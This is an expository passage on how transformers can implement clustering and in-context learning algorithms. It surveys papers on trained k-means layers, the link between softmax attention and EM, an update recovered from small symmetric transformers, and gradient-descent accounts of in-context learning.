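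They then ran the trained layer for 20 rounds on 320 new problems of each type and compared it with Lloyd's algorithm. They report the average logarithm of the objective. The last column converts the difference into a change in the objective itself.

| Distribution of the points | Lloyd's algorithm | Trained layer | Change in objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (as in training) | 5.26 | 5.01 | −23% |
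| Lognormal | 5.24 | 5.00 | −21% |
| Gumbel | 5.26 | 5.07 | −17% |
| Laplace | 5.10 | 4.95 | −14% |
| Cauchy | 3.25 | 3.34 | +10% |

A trained layer can beat Lloyd's algorithm because Lloyd's algorithm stops at the first arrangement it cannot improve, which may be poor if the starting centres are badly placed. With k-means++, which spreads out the starting centres, Lloyd's algorithm reached just under 5.0 on the normal mixtures, about as good as the trained layer from random starts. The trained layer also improved with k-means++, to about 4.85.

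Lloyd's algorithm beat the trained layer on all 15 real data sets. Clarkson and colleagues report a gap of 1% to 7% in the logarithm of the objective, which means the trained layer's objective was about 7% to 43% higher. They attribute the gap to the difference between the real data and the synthetic training problems.

The learned weights also differ from the constructed ones. The product of the query and key matrices has a similar form in three of the four attention operations, but it is more diffuse in the averaging step, so the layer moves the centres differently. Training therefore produced a clustering method other than Lloyd's algorithm.

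### A leaner version

The k-means transformer needs one extra entry per cluster in every token. *Leaner Transformers Can Easily Learn to Cluster* (Park, Clarkson and colleagues, 2026) replaces these entries with a binary code for each cluster, so 1,000 clusters take 10 entries instead of 1,000. Dot products no longer identify matching codes, because the code 000 has a dot product of zero with every code, including itself. The new construction therefore compares codes by squared distance, which is zero only for identical codes. It still reproduces Lloyd's algorithm exactly when attention is infinitely sharp.

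With 1,000 clusters in 32 dimensions, the smaller model ran 12 times faster than the original and used 69% less memory. With six clusters, it was slightly slower. It also needed more training steps than the original in four dimensions, but not in 32. Binary codes may slow training because they make some clusters look more alike than others, which matters when attention isn't perfectly sharp. For example, 000 differs from 001 in one entry and from 111 in three.

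The hand-built layers can be stacked, but Park and colleagues found that when the trained layer received its own output as input, the centres got worse after the first round. The centres improved over several rounds only if a program outside the model took the updated centres, cleared the assignments and built fresh tokens each time. Clarkson and colleagues used the same procedure for their 20 rounds. The experiments therefore show that one layer can learn a useful clustering step, but not that a deep transformer learns to repeat it.

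Cauchy data remained a problem even for layers trained on it. The Cauchy distribution has heavy tails, so some points lie extremely far from their centre. Park and colleagues suspect that these outliers make the smoothed training loss a poor substitute for the true objective, but they have no full explanation. They also do not know which algorithm the successful layers learned. Each layer works only for the number of dimensions and clusters it was trained on.

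### Softmax attention and the EM algorithm

K-means assigns each point entirely to one cluster. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm allows partial assignments. It assumes that the points come from a Gaussian mixture, which means that each point is drawn from one of k normal distributions. Suppose that these are equally common and have the same variance σ² in every direction. The expectation step then computes the probability that point $x_i$ belongs to the cluster with centre $\mu_j$:

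$$r_{ij} = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\|x_i - \mu_j\|^2/2\sigma^2\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{k}\exp\!\big(-\|x_i - \mu_l\|^2/2\sigma^2\big)}$$

This is a softmax, with the point as the query and the centres as the keys. If all centres have the same length, $r_{ij}$ is an ordinary attention weight with β = 1/σ², as in mean shift. For the point at 2 and centres at 0 and 6, the probabilities are 82% and 18% if σ = 2, and 99.8% and 0.2% if σ = 1. As σ goes to zero, the expectation step becomes the assignment step of k-means.

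The maximisation step moves each centre to the average of all points, weighted by these probabilities. Ordinary softmax attention does not compute this average directly, because it would exponentiate the probabilities again. For this step, Clarkson and colleagues use attention without the exponential, which gives soft k-means, a close relative of EM.

He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers versus the EM Algorithm in Multi-class Clustering*, use the connection to prove guarantees for transformers with softmax attention and feed-forward networks. Their proof follows Lloyd's algorithm, which they treat as a special case of EM, though they reverse the usual names of the steps and call the centre update the expectation step. They construct a transformer that approximates each round with 3 + 3k layers for k clusters. The approximation improves with more attention heads and more points.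 *Transformers as Unsupervised Learning Algorithms* (2025) also proves that transformers can implement EM, as well as spectral methods.

He and colleagues then consider a transformer trained on n clustering problems whose correct groups are known. For a new problem with N points in d dimensions, they bound the error, up to constants and logarithmic factors, by

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\Delta^2}{8\sigma^2}\Big) + \sqrt{k}\,C^d\,n^{-1/4} + N^{-3/2}$$

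where Δ is the smallest distance between two centres and C is a constant. No method can do better than the first term in the worst case. It arises because a point ends up nearer the wrong centre when noise carries it more than Δ/2 in that direction, and the probability of this falls roughly like $\exp(-(\Delta/2)^2/2\sigma^2)$. The other terms vanish as the numbers of training problems and points grow.

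In practice the guarantee is weak. To make the middle term as small as the first, n must be about $\exp(\Delta^2/2\sigma^2)$. For centres 6σ apart, this is about 66 million training problems, before counting the factor $C^d$. The theorem also assumes that the transformer is given a good starting solution from spectral clustering and that training finds the weights with the lowest loss. In simulations, He and colleagues left out the starting solution and trained a transformer with three layers and two heads for 300 steps. Its accuracy still followed the trend the theory predicts.

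### Finding the centres without labels

Maulen-Soto, Boyer and Marion (2025), in *Attention-based clustering*, study what gradient descent finds when the correct groups are unknown. Their points come from two equally common clusters, whose centres $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ have length 1 and are at right angles. The centres are the same in every prompt. The layer has two linear attention heads, each with a single trainable vector of length 1, here called $u$ and $v$. It replaces each token by

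$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{2\lambda}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(\langle x_i, u\rangle\langle u, x_j\rangle + \langle x_i, v\rangle\langle v, x_j\rangle\big)\,x_j$$

where λ is a scaling factor. Suppose that $u = \mu_0$ and $v = \mu_1$, and that there is little noise. A token from the first cluster then gives a weight near 1 to tokens from its own cluster and near 0 to the others. About half the tokens are in its cluster, so with λ near 1 the output is close to the cluster's average.

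The training loss is the mean squared distance between each token and its output. Maulen-Soto and colleagues prove that gradient descent brings $u$ and $v$ to the true centres, or to their opposites, which give the same output. But the proof requires $u$ to start at a right angle to $\mu_1$ and $v$ at a right angle to $\mu_0$, and choosing such a start requires knowing something about the centres. With noisy data, $u$ and $v$ must also start at right angles to each other.

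The starting point matters because, under this formula, the output does not change when perpendicular $u$ and $v$ rotate together within the plane that contains the two centres. For example, $(\mu_0 + \mu_1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(\mu_0 - \mu_1)/\sqrt{2}$ give the same loss as the centres. The loss can therefore identify at most the plane, not where the centres lie within it. In experiments with unrestricted starting points, each head learned a mixture of both centres.

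Maulen-Soto and colleagues solve this by adding a penalty proportional to the average of $\langle u, x\rangle^2\langle v, x\rangle^2$, which is high when both heads respond to the same token. Without noise, it is zero at the true centres and 1/4 at the mixtures above. With this penalty, training recovered the centres from unrestricted starting points, to within about 0.001 for σ = 0.3 and about 0.1 for σ = 1.

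They also consider prompts that each have their own pair of centres, which two fixed vectors cannot match. They use one head per dimension, with all the vectors at right angles, so that the query-key product becomes the identity and nothing remains to be trained:

$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{2\lambda}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\langle x_i, x_j\rangle\,x_j$$

In a long prompt, the tokens vary most within the plane of their two centres. With λ = 1/(1 + 2σ²), this operation leaves the part of a token in that plane unchanged and multiplies the rest by 2σ²/(1 + 2σ²), or about 0.15 for σ = 0.3. In 32 dimensions, the average squared distance from a token to its centre falls from 2.88 to 0.24. Attention can therefore tighten the clusters in a new prompt without training, but the noise within the plane, which makes the two clusters overlap, stays the same.

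### Language models given numbers as text

*In-Context Clustering with Large Language Models* (Wang, Ren and Wilson, 2025) tested whether pretrained language models can cluster numeric data. Each prompt listed 10 to 50 points with one to four coordinates, rounded to two decimals, and specified the number of clusters. The model had to give each point one label. Accuracy is the share of points labeled correctly under the best matching of the model's clusters to the true ones.

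They drew the points around random centres from a t-distribution. With 100 degrees of freedom it is almost normal, and with one it is the Cauchy distribution. These are the accuracies for three clusters in three dimensions:

| Method | 1 degree of freedom | 2 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 68.0% | 89.1% | 97.1% |
| GPT-4o | 77.8% | 89.6% | 96.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% | 61.2% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on clustering | 90.7% | 95.4% | 97.9% |

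Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, which they had not trained for clustering, did about as well as k-means on nearly normal data and better on heavy-tailed data. A smaller Llama model did much worse until they fine-tuned it on about 100,000 clustering problems with correct labels. Newer models may well score higher than either.

The good results on Cauchy data are compatible with the failures of the trained k-means layers because the two studies scored their models differently. Clarkson and colleagues used squared distance, which Lloyd's algorithm reduces, while Wang and colleagues checked whether their models recovered the true groups. A single outlier can pull a k-means centre far from its group, so on such data a low squared distance may not mean that the groups are correct.

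Wang and colleagues also examined attention in Llama 3.1 8B. For each pair of points, they averaged the attention between the tokens of one and the tokens of the other. In the middle layers, points attended more to earlier points from the same cluster. They corrected the matrix of averages for the causal mask, made it symmetric and applied spectral clustering, a classical method that groups points by their pairwise similarities. Clustering with the best layer's attention was 85% accurate overall, compared with 74% for the model's written answers.

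The advantage depends on the data, as their results for two clusters show:

| Dimensions | Degrees of freedom | Written answer | Attention, layer 23 | Attention, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 68% | 68% |
| 1 | 100 | 77% | 79% | 79% |
| 2 | 1 | 69% | 71% | 75% |
| 2 | 100 | 75% | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 1 | 64% | 68% | 77% |
| 3 | 100 | 71% | 85% | 88% |

Choosing the best layer requires the correct labels, so the column for layer 23 is the fairer comparison. Attention has almost no advantage in one dimension but a large one in two and three dimensions when the data are nearly normal. With two clusters, putting every point in the same group scores at least 50%, so the written answers for three dimensions are not impressive.

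The pretrained model therefore represents similarities between points that it does not fully use in its answers. The attention from the answer labels to the points showed clusters only after fine-tuning, when the written answers also became more accurate than spectral clustering of the attention. These measurements do not establish how the model recognises similar points. Nearby numbers often share leading digits, so attention to matching digits could produce part of this pattern.

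The order of the points can also affect a language model's answer, because the model has a causal mask and position information. The k-means transformer has neither, so shuffling the points only shuffles its assignments. When Wang and colleagues shuffled Cauchy data with two clusters in three dimensions, GPT-4o's accuracy had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points across five orders, compared with 4 for both k-means and the fine-tuned Llama model. On nearly normal data, the standard deviation was at most 1 point for all three.

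## An algorithm recovered from small trained transformers

The clustering algorithms discussed so far sort unlabelled points into groups, whereas in-context learning has to produce a label for a test input. In *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (2026), Patrick Lutz and four colleagues at Boston University describe a procedure that can do both. They trained small transformers to predict labels from demonstrations, then extracted a formula for what each layer does from the trained weights. With suitable settings, this formula separates the demonstrations into one group per class and moves the test input towards one of the groups. Each token is a whole demonstration, so token clustering and label clustering are the same here.

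### The task and the models

Each prompt contains a new classification problem with three classes in seven dimensions. Each class has a random unit vector $w_k$, which is not given to the model. An input belongs to the class whose vector has the largest dot product with it. The prompt contains 64 demonstrations and a test input, all with normally distributed coordinates. Inputs can fall arbitrarily close to the boundaries between classes, so two nearly identical demonstrations can have different labels.

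As in the single-layer proofs, a token consists of an input $x_i$ followed by its label $y_i$. The label of the first class is (1, 0, 0), and the test input has (0, 0, 0) in place of a label. The transformers have one attention head per layer, no feed-forward networks and no normalisation. A mask prevents every token, including the test token, from attending to the test token, so the test input does not influence the demonstrations.

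Lutz and colleagues trained models with one, two and five layers for 20,000 steps. Each step used 8,192 new prompts, so each model saw about 164 million different problems. They compared the models with logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, two standard methods that separate classes with a straight boundary. They fitted both methods separately to each prompt. The transformers were competitive with both. Accuracy rose with depth, and one layer was not enough to solve the task.

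### Random permutations that make the weights readable

The trained weight matrices showed little visible pattern, partly because a network can do the same calculation in many coordinate systems. For example, it might store intermediate results in coordinates that rotate from layer to layer. If later layers account for the rotation, the answers are still correct, but the weights look disordered.

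The task itself has no preferred coordinates. The correct answer stays the same if one reorders the seven coordinates of all inputs in the same way, and renaming the classes only renames the answer. Lutz and colleagues trained a second set of models that had to respect these symmetries in every layer. Each layer shuffles the seven feature entries and, separately, the three label entries, then applies attention and reverses the shuffle:

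$$Z \leftarrow Z + \text{Attention}(ZP)\,P^{\top}$$

Here $Z$ contains one token per row, and $P$ is a random permutation, redrawn for every layer, prompt and training step. A fixed permutation would have no effect, because the weights could absorb it. Redrawing it forces each layer to work equally well in every order. After training, the weights hardly depend on the order, so the models can run without the shuffling.

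The query and key matrices affect the attention scores only through their product, which has 10 × 10 = 100 entries. If this product must be the same in every order, only six numbers remain free. Two describe the feature block (one for its diagonal, one for the rest), two describe the label block in the same way, and one describes each of the two blocks that mix features with labels. The same holds for the product of the value matrix and the output matrix that follows it.

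In the trained models, three of the six numbers were close to zero. These were the numbers for the two mixed blocks and for the off-diagonal entries of the feature block. The label block's two numbers had a nearly fixed relation, which amounts to subtracting the average of a label's entries. This leaves two numbers per product and four per layer, so 20 numbers describe a five-layer model.

The permutations impose part of this simple form, and the models learn the rest in training. For example, they learn to compare features only with features and labels only with labels.

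### Does the simplified model behave like the original?

Lutz and colleagues compared the two sets of models on the same prompts to check whether the permutations had led to a different solution, which would have made the readable weights of little use. They measured the probability each model assigned to the correct class, how its scores responded to small changes in the test input, and how strongly they responded to changes in each demonstration.

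The rank correlation was above 0.95 for responses to the test input and about 0.8 for responses to the demonstrations. Two ordinary models trained from different random starts agreed with each other about as well. On different prompts, the correlations were near zero. When the researchers averaged the predicted probabilities over five training runs, the two sets agreed with an R² above 0.98 on 10,000 problems, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Accuracy also matched across models with 2 to 16 layers, inputs with 6 to 18 dimensions and prompts with 8 to 40 demonstrations.

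Replacing the weights with two numbers per product made the match slightly worse. The extracted formula reproduced the ordinary models' predictions with an R² of about 0.9, down from about 0.96 before this last simplification.

This is stronger evidence than a pattern in the hidden states would be, since the formula calculates the whole prediction from the prompt.

### The recovered update

Each layer first calculates attention weights from two kinds of similarity:

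$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\!\big(\alpha\langle x_i, x_j\rangle + \gamma\langle \bar y_i, \bar y_j\rangle\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}\exp\!\big(\alpha\langle x_i, x_k\rangle + \gamma\langle \bar y_i, \bar y_k\rangle\big)}$$

It then uses the same weights to move the features and the labels:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \alpha'\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad y_i \leftarrow y_i + \gamma'\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{ij}\,\bar y_j$$

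The sums run over the $n$ demonstrations, while $i$ can index a demonstration or the test token. The factors α and γ are the sharpness for features and labels, respectively, and α′ and γ′ are the step sizes. Each layer has its own values for these four parameters. After the last layer, the test token's label entries are the class scores.

The bar marks a centred label, which is the label minus the average of its entries. With three classes, (1, 0, 0) becomes (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). The dot product of two centred labels is 2/3 if they agree and −1/3 if they differ. These two values differ by 1 for any number of classes, so label agreement multiplies a demonstration's weight by $e^{\gamma}$, which is about 148 at γ = 5.

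The test token has no label at first, so its attention in the first layer depends on features alone. Its first label update is kernel regression on the centred labels, multiplied by γ′. Later layers go beyond kernel regression because the demonstrations have moved and the test token has a provisional label. Lutz and colleagues contrast this with accounts based on gradient descent, in which the inputs stay fixed and only a classifier changes.

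Features and labels share attention weights because each layer has only one head. With a second head, a layer could use different weights for each.

### One update worked through

For their simulations, Lutz and colleagues set α = 1, γ = 5, α′ = 0.08 and γ′ = 0.1 in every layer. As a two-dimensional example, suppose class A has demonstrations A1 at (0.3, 0.6) and A2 at (0.3, −0.6), and class B has B1 at (−0.3, 0.6) and B2 at (−0.3, −0.6). The test input is at (0.5, 0.2), on the same side as class A.

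A1 is 0.6 away from B1 but 1.2 away from A2, so a method that ignores labels would tend to group A1 with B1. The first layer gives A1 these attention weights:

| Attends to | Feature product | Label product | Score | Weight | Weight if γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 2.95 | 66.9% | 36.6% |
| A2 | −0.27 | 0.5 | 2.23 | 32.6% | 17.8% |
| B1 | 0.27 | −0.5 | −2.23 | 0.4% | 30.6% |
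| B2 | −0.45 | −0.5 | −2.95 | 0.2% | 14.9% |

Without the label term, A1 would attend more to B1 than to A2. With it, almost all the weight stays within class A. The weighted average of the inputs is (0.297, 0.207), so A1 moves to

$$(0.3, 0.6) + 0.08\,(0.297, 0.207) = (0.324, 0.617)$$

Its label changes from (1, 0) to (1.049, −0.049). The other three demonstrations move in the mirror-image way.

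The test input's feature products with A1, A2, B1 and B2 are 0.27, 0.03, −0.03 and −0.27. It has no label yet, so these products alone determine its attention weights, which are 32.2%, 25.3%, 23.8% and 18.7%. Class A gets 57% of the attention and class B gets 43%. The test input moves slightly, to (0.504, 0.206), and its label becomes (0.007, −0.007).

This small lead for class A affects the next layer, where the test token also attends by label. In the second layer, label agreement contributes about a quarter as much as the features to its preference for class A. By the fifth layer, it contributes about twice as much as the features. Repeating the update gives:

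| After layer | Distance between class means | Distance within a class | Test token's attention on class A in this layer | Lead of A over B in the test label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1.20 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 1.23 | 57% | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 1.40 | 79% | 0.21 |
| 10 | 1.29 | 1.71 | over 99.9% | 1.15 |

Converted to a probability with the softmax, the lead after ten layers gives class A 76%.

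### Why the classes separate

The separation is easiest to derive when label agreement dominates, meaning that γ is much larger than α. The weight that a demonstration gives to other classes then shrinks like $e^{-\gamma}$ and disappears in the limit. Suppose also that α is small enough for a demonstration to attend equally to all members of its own class. The weighted average is then the class mean $\mu_c$, and each demonstration of class $c$ moves according to

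$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \alpha'\mu_c$$

All members of the class receive the same addition, so the difference $x_i - x_j$ between two of them does not change. Averaging the update over the class gives

$$\mu_c \leftarrow (1 + \alpha')\,\mu_c$$

Each layer multiplies all class means, and therefore the distances between them, by 1 + α′. With α′ = 0.08, the distances grow by 47% in five layers and 116% in ten. The classes become more distinct because they move apart while keeping their size.

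The worked example departs from this limit because α = 1 is not negligible there. A1's weight on itself is twice its weight on A2, so the distance within the class also grows. In the first layer it grows by 2.8%, while the distance between the means grows by 7.9%. After ten layers, the ratio of the distance between the means to the distance within the class has risen from 0.5 to 0.76. In the limit it would have reached 1.08.

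The gain also stops, because as the vectors grow longer, their dot products increase and each demonstration attends increasingly to itself. Eventually all distances grow by the same 8% per layer. In the example, the ratio levels off near 0.87 after about 20 layers.

Setting α to zero would avoid this, but the test token starts without a label, so without the feature term it would attend equally to every demonstration and could not favour any class in a balanced prompt. α therefore has to be small enough for the demonstrations to cluster by label, but large enough for the test token to initially favour the correct class.

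Lutz and colleagues also prove a result that allows any positive α, still in the limit where γ dominates. They measure separation along the true class directions:

$$M = \sum_{c \neq c'} \langle w_c - w_{c'},\ \mu_c - \mu_{c'}\rangle$$

$M$ rises in every layer. A demonstration of class $c$ has a larger dot product with $w_c$ than with any other class direction, and so does any weighted average of such demonstrations. Adding the average therefore keeps each demonstration on the correct side of every boundary and moves its class mean further from the boundaries. But $M$ would also rise if all vectors grew longer, so the theorem does not by itself show that the classes become more distinct relative to the length of the vectors.

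### When the test input provably joins the right class

The main theorem of Lutz and colleagues concerns the test input. It assumes that the demonstrations follow the label-dominated limit, that all classes have equally many demonstrations, that no input is longer than 1 and that α′ is below 1. It also requires two gaps to be positive:

- The test gap Δ is the smallest dot product of the test input with any demonstration of its own class, minus the largest with any demonstration of another class.
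- The training gap Γ is the smallest dot product between two demonstrations of that class, minus the largest between one of them and a demonstration of another class.

If $m$ is the smaller of the two gaps and there are $K$ classes, α must be large enough that

$$\alpha\Delta \ge \log K + \log\!\Big(1 + \frac{2}{m}\Big)$$

Under these conditions, the test gap grows by a factor of at least 1 + α′ in every layer. After an initial phase, the correct label's lead in the test token also grows exponentially, at a rate set by γ′.

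In the proof, the share of attention that the test token gives to wrong classes is at most $K e^{-\alpha\Delta}$. The condition on α keeps this share below $m/(m + 2)$, so the pull of the correct class outweighs that of all the others. The test gap then grows, which reduces the share further in the next layer. With three classes and both gaps equal to 0.5, the share must be at most 20%, and α at least 5.4. If both gaps are 0.1, the share must be at most 4.8%, and α at least about 41.

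Both the training gap and the test gap must be positive, though a sharper α can compensate for a small test gap. Typical prompts from the main task don't have a positive training gap, because two nearly identical demonstrations on opposite sides of a boundary have a large dot product, while two at opposite edges of the same class may have a small or negative one. The theorem therefore applies to well-separated groups, but the models learned to classify inputs that don't form such groups.

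The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the worked example, the test gap is only 0.06 and the training gap is −0.54, yet the test input ends up with the correct label.

### Nearest centroids, wrong labels and unlabelled points

Lutz and colleagues then trained new models on three other tasks. On each task, the symmetric models' weights had the same structure, though the four values per layer could differ.

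In the first task, each class has a random centre, or centroid, and an input belongs to the class with the nearest one. The inputs are positioned independently of the centroids, so they do not cluster around them. With five classes, the transformer was more accurate than both a nearest-neighbour rule and a majority vote among the five nearest demonstrations. This is evidence that the model uses more of the prompt than the labels of nearby demonstrations.

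In the second experiment, each label in the original task had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random wrong one. Accuracy stayed comparable to that of logistic regression and the support vector machine. The formula suggests why, since it averages over many demonstrations. With three equally common classes, 70% of the demonstrations labelled A belong to class A, and 15% belong to each of the others. The mean of the inputs labelled A is therefore 0.7 times the true mean of A, plus 0.15 times each of the other two means. The difference between the means for labels A and B is then

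$$(0.7 - 0.15)(\mu_A - \mu_B) = 0.55\,(\mu_A - \mu_B)$$

On average, wrong labels shorten the distance between the classes but leave its direction unchanged.

In the third task, which is semi-supervised, each prompt had 8 labelled demonstrations and 0, 8, 24 or 120 unlabelled ones. Unlabelled inputs could not have helped in the original task, because their distribution does not depend on the class directions. Lutz and colleagues therefore shifted every input by 0.5 in the direction of its class, so that the classes formed loose groups.

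Adding unlabelled points raised the accuracy of a five-layer transformer from about 75% to over 80%. Logistic regression and the support vector machine use only the labelled points, so their accuracy stayed flat. Label spreading, a classical method that passes labels along a network of similar points, did worse than either. When random noise replaced the unlabelled points, the transformer no longer beat the support vector machine, so the improvement must come from the positions of the points rather than the longer prompt.

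In the recovered update, an unlabelled point starts out like the test token. It first attends using features alone and takes on a weak label from the labelled demonstrations it resembles. In later layers it can pass this label on, so the test input can receive evidence from labelled points it does not resemble.

The researchers also ran the formula by itself on two-dimensional data, with parameters chosen by hand. It separated elongated clusters and concentric rings, but they found no parameters that reliably separated two intertwined spirals. They attribute this failure to the classes' tangled shapes and nearly identical means. The means can't be the whole explanation, because the formula separated concentric rings, which also share a centre.

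### How the update differs from mean shift

The recovered update resembles blurring mean shift, since all demonstrations move at once. An earlier version of the paper, *Symmetry Reveals the In-Context Classifier*, was subtitled "Transformers Implement Mean-Shift Dynamics". Lutz and colleagues later dropped that wording from the title and the abstract. In the final abstract, they write that a "geometry-driven algorithmic motif" can provably amplify class separation, whereas in the earlier abstract they stated that it does.

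The more cautious wording fits the evidence better. The permutations and fidelity checks show that trained models use some member of a family of updates. The proofs and simulations of separation concern members of this family with fixed, hand-picked values and strong label agreement. A trained model's values differ between layers and may not meet the conditions of the proofs.

Even with those values, the algorithm differs from classical mean shift in several ways, most obviously in its label term. Mean shift groups points by position alone, whereas a large γ produces one group for each label in the prompt, regardless of how the points are arranged.

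The steps differ as well. A mean-shift step of size η moves a point part of the way to the average $m_i$ of its surroundings, while the transformer adds a multiple of the average to the point:

$$\text{mean shift: } x_i \leftarrow (1 - \eta)x_i + \eta\, m_i, \qquad \text{transformer: } x_i \leftarrow x_i + \alpha' m_i$$

In the label-dominated limit, the transformer's step enlarges the class means and leaves the differences within each class unchanged, whereas a mean-shift step would keep the means in place and shrink those differences. The two steps are equivalent up to scale, since dividing the transformer's result by 1 + α′ gives a mean-shift step with η = α′/(1 + α′), or 0.074 for α′ = 0.08. Lutz and colleagues' statement that points of a class contract towards a shared prototype is therefore true only relative to the growing distances between the classes.

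The scale still matters for later layers because attention depends on dot products. If all inputs grow by 8% per layer, their dot products grow by 17%, which has the same effect as raising α. After five layers, the features have about 2.2 times as much weight in attention as at the start, whereas classical mean shift keeps its bandwidth fixed.

Dot products also grow with vector length, so demonstrations far from the origin get extra weight. In this task, these tend to lie further from the class boundaries, so the extra weight may well be useful. It would be harmful in a task where the distant points are outliers.

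Mean shift can follow clusters of complex, non-convex shape, as *FLSL* points out. The label-dominated update instead draws all demonstrations with the same label towards a common mean, which suits classes that each occupy a single region.

### What the small models leave out

Lutz and colleagues omitted feed-forward networks, normalisation and multiple heads so that they could identify the model's calculation. Adding normalisation would change the recovered update most directly, because the class means separate partly through growth in the vectors, which normalisation would remove. The equivalence up to scale suggests that the update would then look more like ordinary mean shift, with shrinking classes, but this would need a separate test. With multiple heads, one head could compare features and another could compare labels. A feed-forward network could change the features between layers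 in ways that no weighted average can.

The tasks also suit the method unusually well because their coordinates and classes are interchangeable, so a solution that treats them alike loses no accuracy. Pretrained language models lack this symmetry. In a prompt with film reviews, "positive" and "negative" already have meanings, and swapping them may make the task harder. If a model relies on the learned meanings of these words, forcing it to treat them alike would remove part of the mechanism under study. Lutz and colleagues describe their method as best suited to mechanisms that are unaffected by such permutations, and they leave open when transformers need to break the symmetry.

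The prompt format has the same drawback as in the single-layer proofs. These models can compare labels from the first layer on, but a language model would have to combine each input with its label before it could use this update.

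## Small-model tests of rival accounts of in-context learning

The label-aware update recovered from small transformers makes predictions from similarities between demonstrations. In one of two rival accounts of in-context learning, attention layers use the demonstrations to carry out gradient descent, the method normally used to train a network's weights. In the other, the model infers how each class is distributed and applies the statistically best decision rule. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, by Lutz and colleagues, calls gradient descent a "misleading abstraction" for in-context classification. But the accounts overlap, and several experiments that seem to favour one fit another equally well.

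### Attention layers as learning steps

The gradient-descent account grew out of work on linear regression. The transformer in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) learned to predict random linear functions of 20 variables from demonstrations. Its error was 0.02 after 20 demonstrations, enough for least squares to reach zero error, and 0.0006 after 40. This raised the question of which algorithm the network runs.

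An answer came from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Take a linear model that predicts $Wx$, and measure its squared error on $n$ demonstrations. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes $W$ by

$$\Delta W = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - Wx_i)\,x_i^{\top}$$

If $W$ starts at zero, the prediction for a test input $x$ after one gradient descent step is $\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i\langle x_i, x\rangle$. A linear attention layer can compute this sum by using the inputs as queries and keys and the labels as values. It does not have to store $W$, because it can subtract the step's prediction for each demonstration from that demonstration's label. The next layer then works on the remaining errors.

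To test whether training produces this solution, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on prompts with ten demonstrations in ten dimensions. Its predictions were almost the same as those of one gradient step, and its error grew in the same way when the inputs or functions were larger than in training. The trained weights also matched the hand-built ones, in that averaging the two sets, after a correction of scale, gave the same loss as either set alone. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2024) proves that such a layer cannot do better than one gradient step on this kind of task.

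Models with two or five layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a variant, GD++, that also changes the inputs in each layer:

$$x_j \leftarrow x_j - \gamma\sum_{i=1}^{n}\langle x_i, x_j\rangle\,x_i$$

This shrinks the directions in which the inputs vary most, which speeds up gradient descent. Because of the minus sign, each input moves away from those it resembles, which is the opposite of token clustering. Tokens move apart in the same way in the sphere model when the value matrix is minus the identity.

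Softmax attention fitted the account less well, since a single softmax head could not match one gradient step. For small scores, the exponential is roughly 1 plus the score, and the 1 adds an unwanted average of all labels to the prediction. A trained layer with two heads largely cancelled this term by subtracting one head from the other, but it still had difficulty matching gradient descent's loss.

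Von Oswald and colleagues also trained a two-layer model on prompts that gave inputs and labels as separate tokens. The first layer learned to copy each label into the token of its input, and the model's loss then fell to that of one gradient step. The single-layer proofs assume that each input already shares a token with its label, and this experiment shows that a model can learn to combine them itself, at least for a simple regression task.

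### One step from zero is a vote by similarity

The same calculation works for curved functions if a kernel $k$ replaces the dot product. Start with a function $f_0$ that is zero everywhere and descend the squared error:

$$f_{t+1}(x) = f_t(x) + \eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - f_t(x_i)\big)\,k(x_i, x)$$

In the first step every $f_0(x_i)$ is zero, so the errors are the labels themselves and

$$f_1(x) = \eta\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,k(x_i, x)$$

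This is a sum of labels weighted by similarity to the test input, and it differs from kernel regression only by a factor that is the same for every label. Von Oswald and colleagues noted the equivalence and added that the kernel view is limited because it covers only one layer.

The overlap matters for *Softmax ≥ Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025), the most careful test of whether softmax attention performs gradient descent. Each prompt had 100 demonstrations on a sphere, divided equally among five classes. Random directions defined the classes, as in the main task of Lutz and colleagues. The model was a single attention layer without a feed-forward network.

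Classification models usually minimise cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability for the correct class, instead of squared error. One step from zero still gives a vote. At the start, each of the $C$ classes has probability $1/C$, so the error on demonstration $i$ is its label vector minus $1/C$ in every entry. The subtracted part adds the same amount to every class score, and the softmax that turns scores into probabilities ignores such a common amount. With softmax attention weights $a_i$, the class scores become

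$$c\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,y_i$$

This formula has two adjustable numbers, the factor $c$ and the sharpness β inside the attention weights. In five dimensions, the trained layer's loss, confidence and probability for the correct class closely matched the formula on individual prompts. The match was looser in ten dimensions, apparently because training had not finished. In three dimensions, Dragutinović and colleagues read $c = 7.15$ and, in this report's notation, β ≈ 11 directly from the weights. With these values, if one class receives 60% of the attention and one other class receives 40%, the first gets a probability of 78%.

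They also separated the benefit of softmax's trainable width from that of its varying learning rate. A layer with its sharpness fixed at β = 1 did much worse than one that could learn it, in line with the proofs that training sets the width of the window. Kernel gradient descent with a tuned width but a constant learning rate was about as accurate as the trained layer, but its predicted probabilities were worse. Softmax divides by the total similarity, which lowers the learning rate where many demonstrations surround the test input. These regions often contain several classes, so predictions there should be more cautious.

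Since the fitted formula is also kernel regression multiplied by $c$, the experiment is good evidence for both accounts and cannot favour either.

In a minority of runs, more often when there were few classes, the layer attended to the most distant demonstrations and subtracted their labels instead of copying from near neighbours. This is still a vote by similarity, but it is not a search for the nearest examples.

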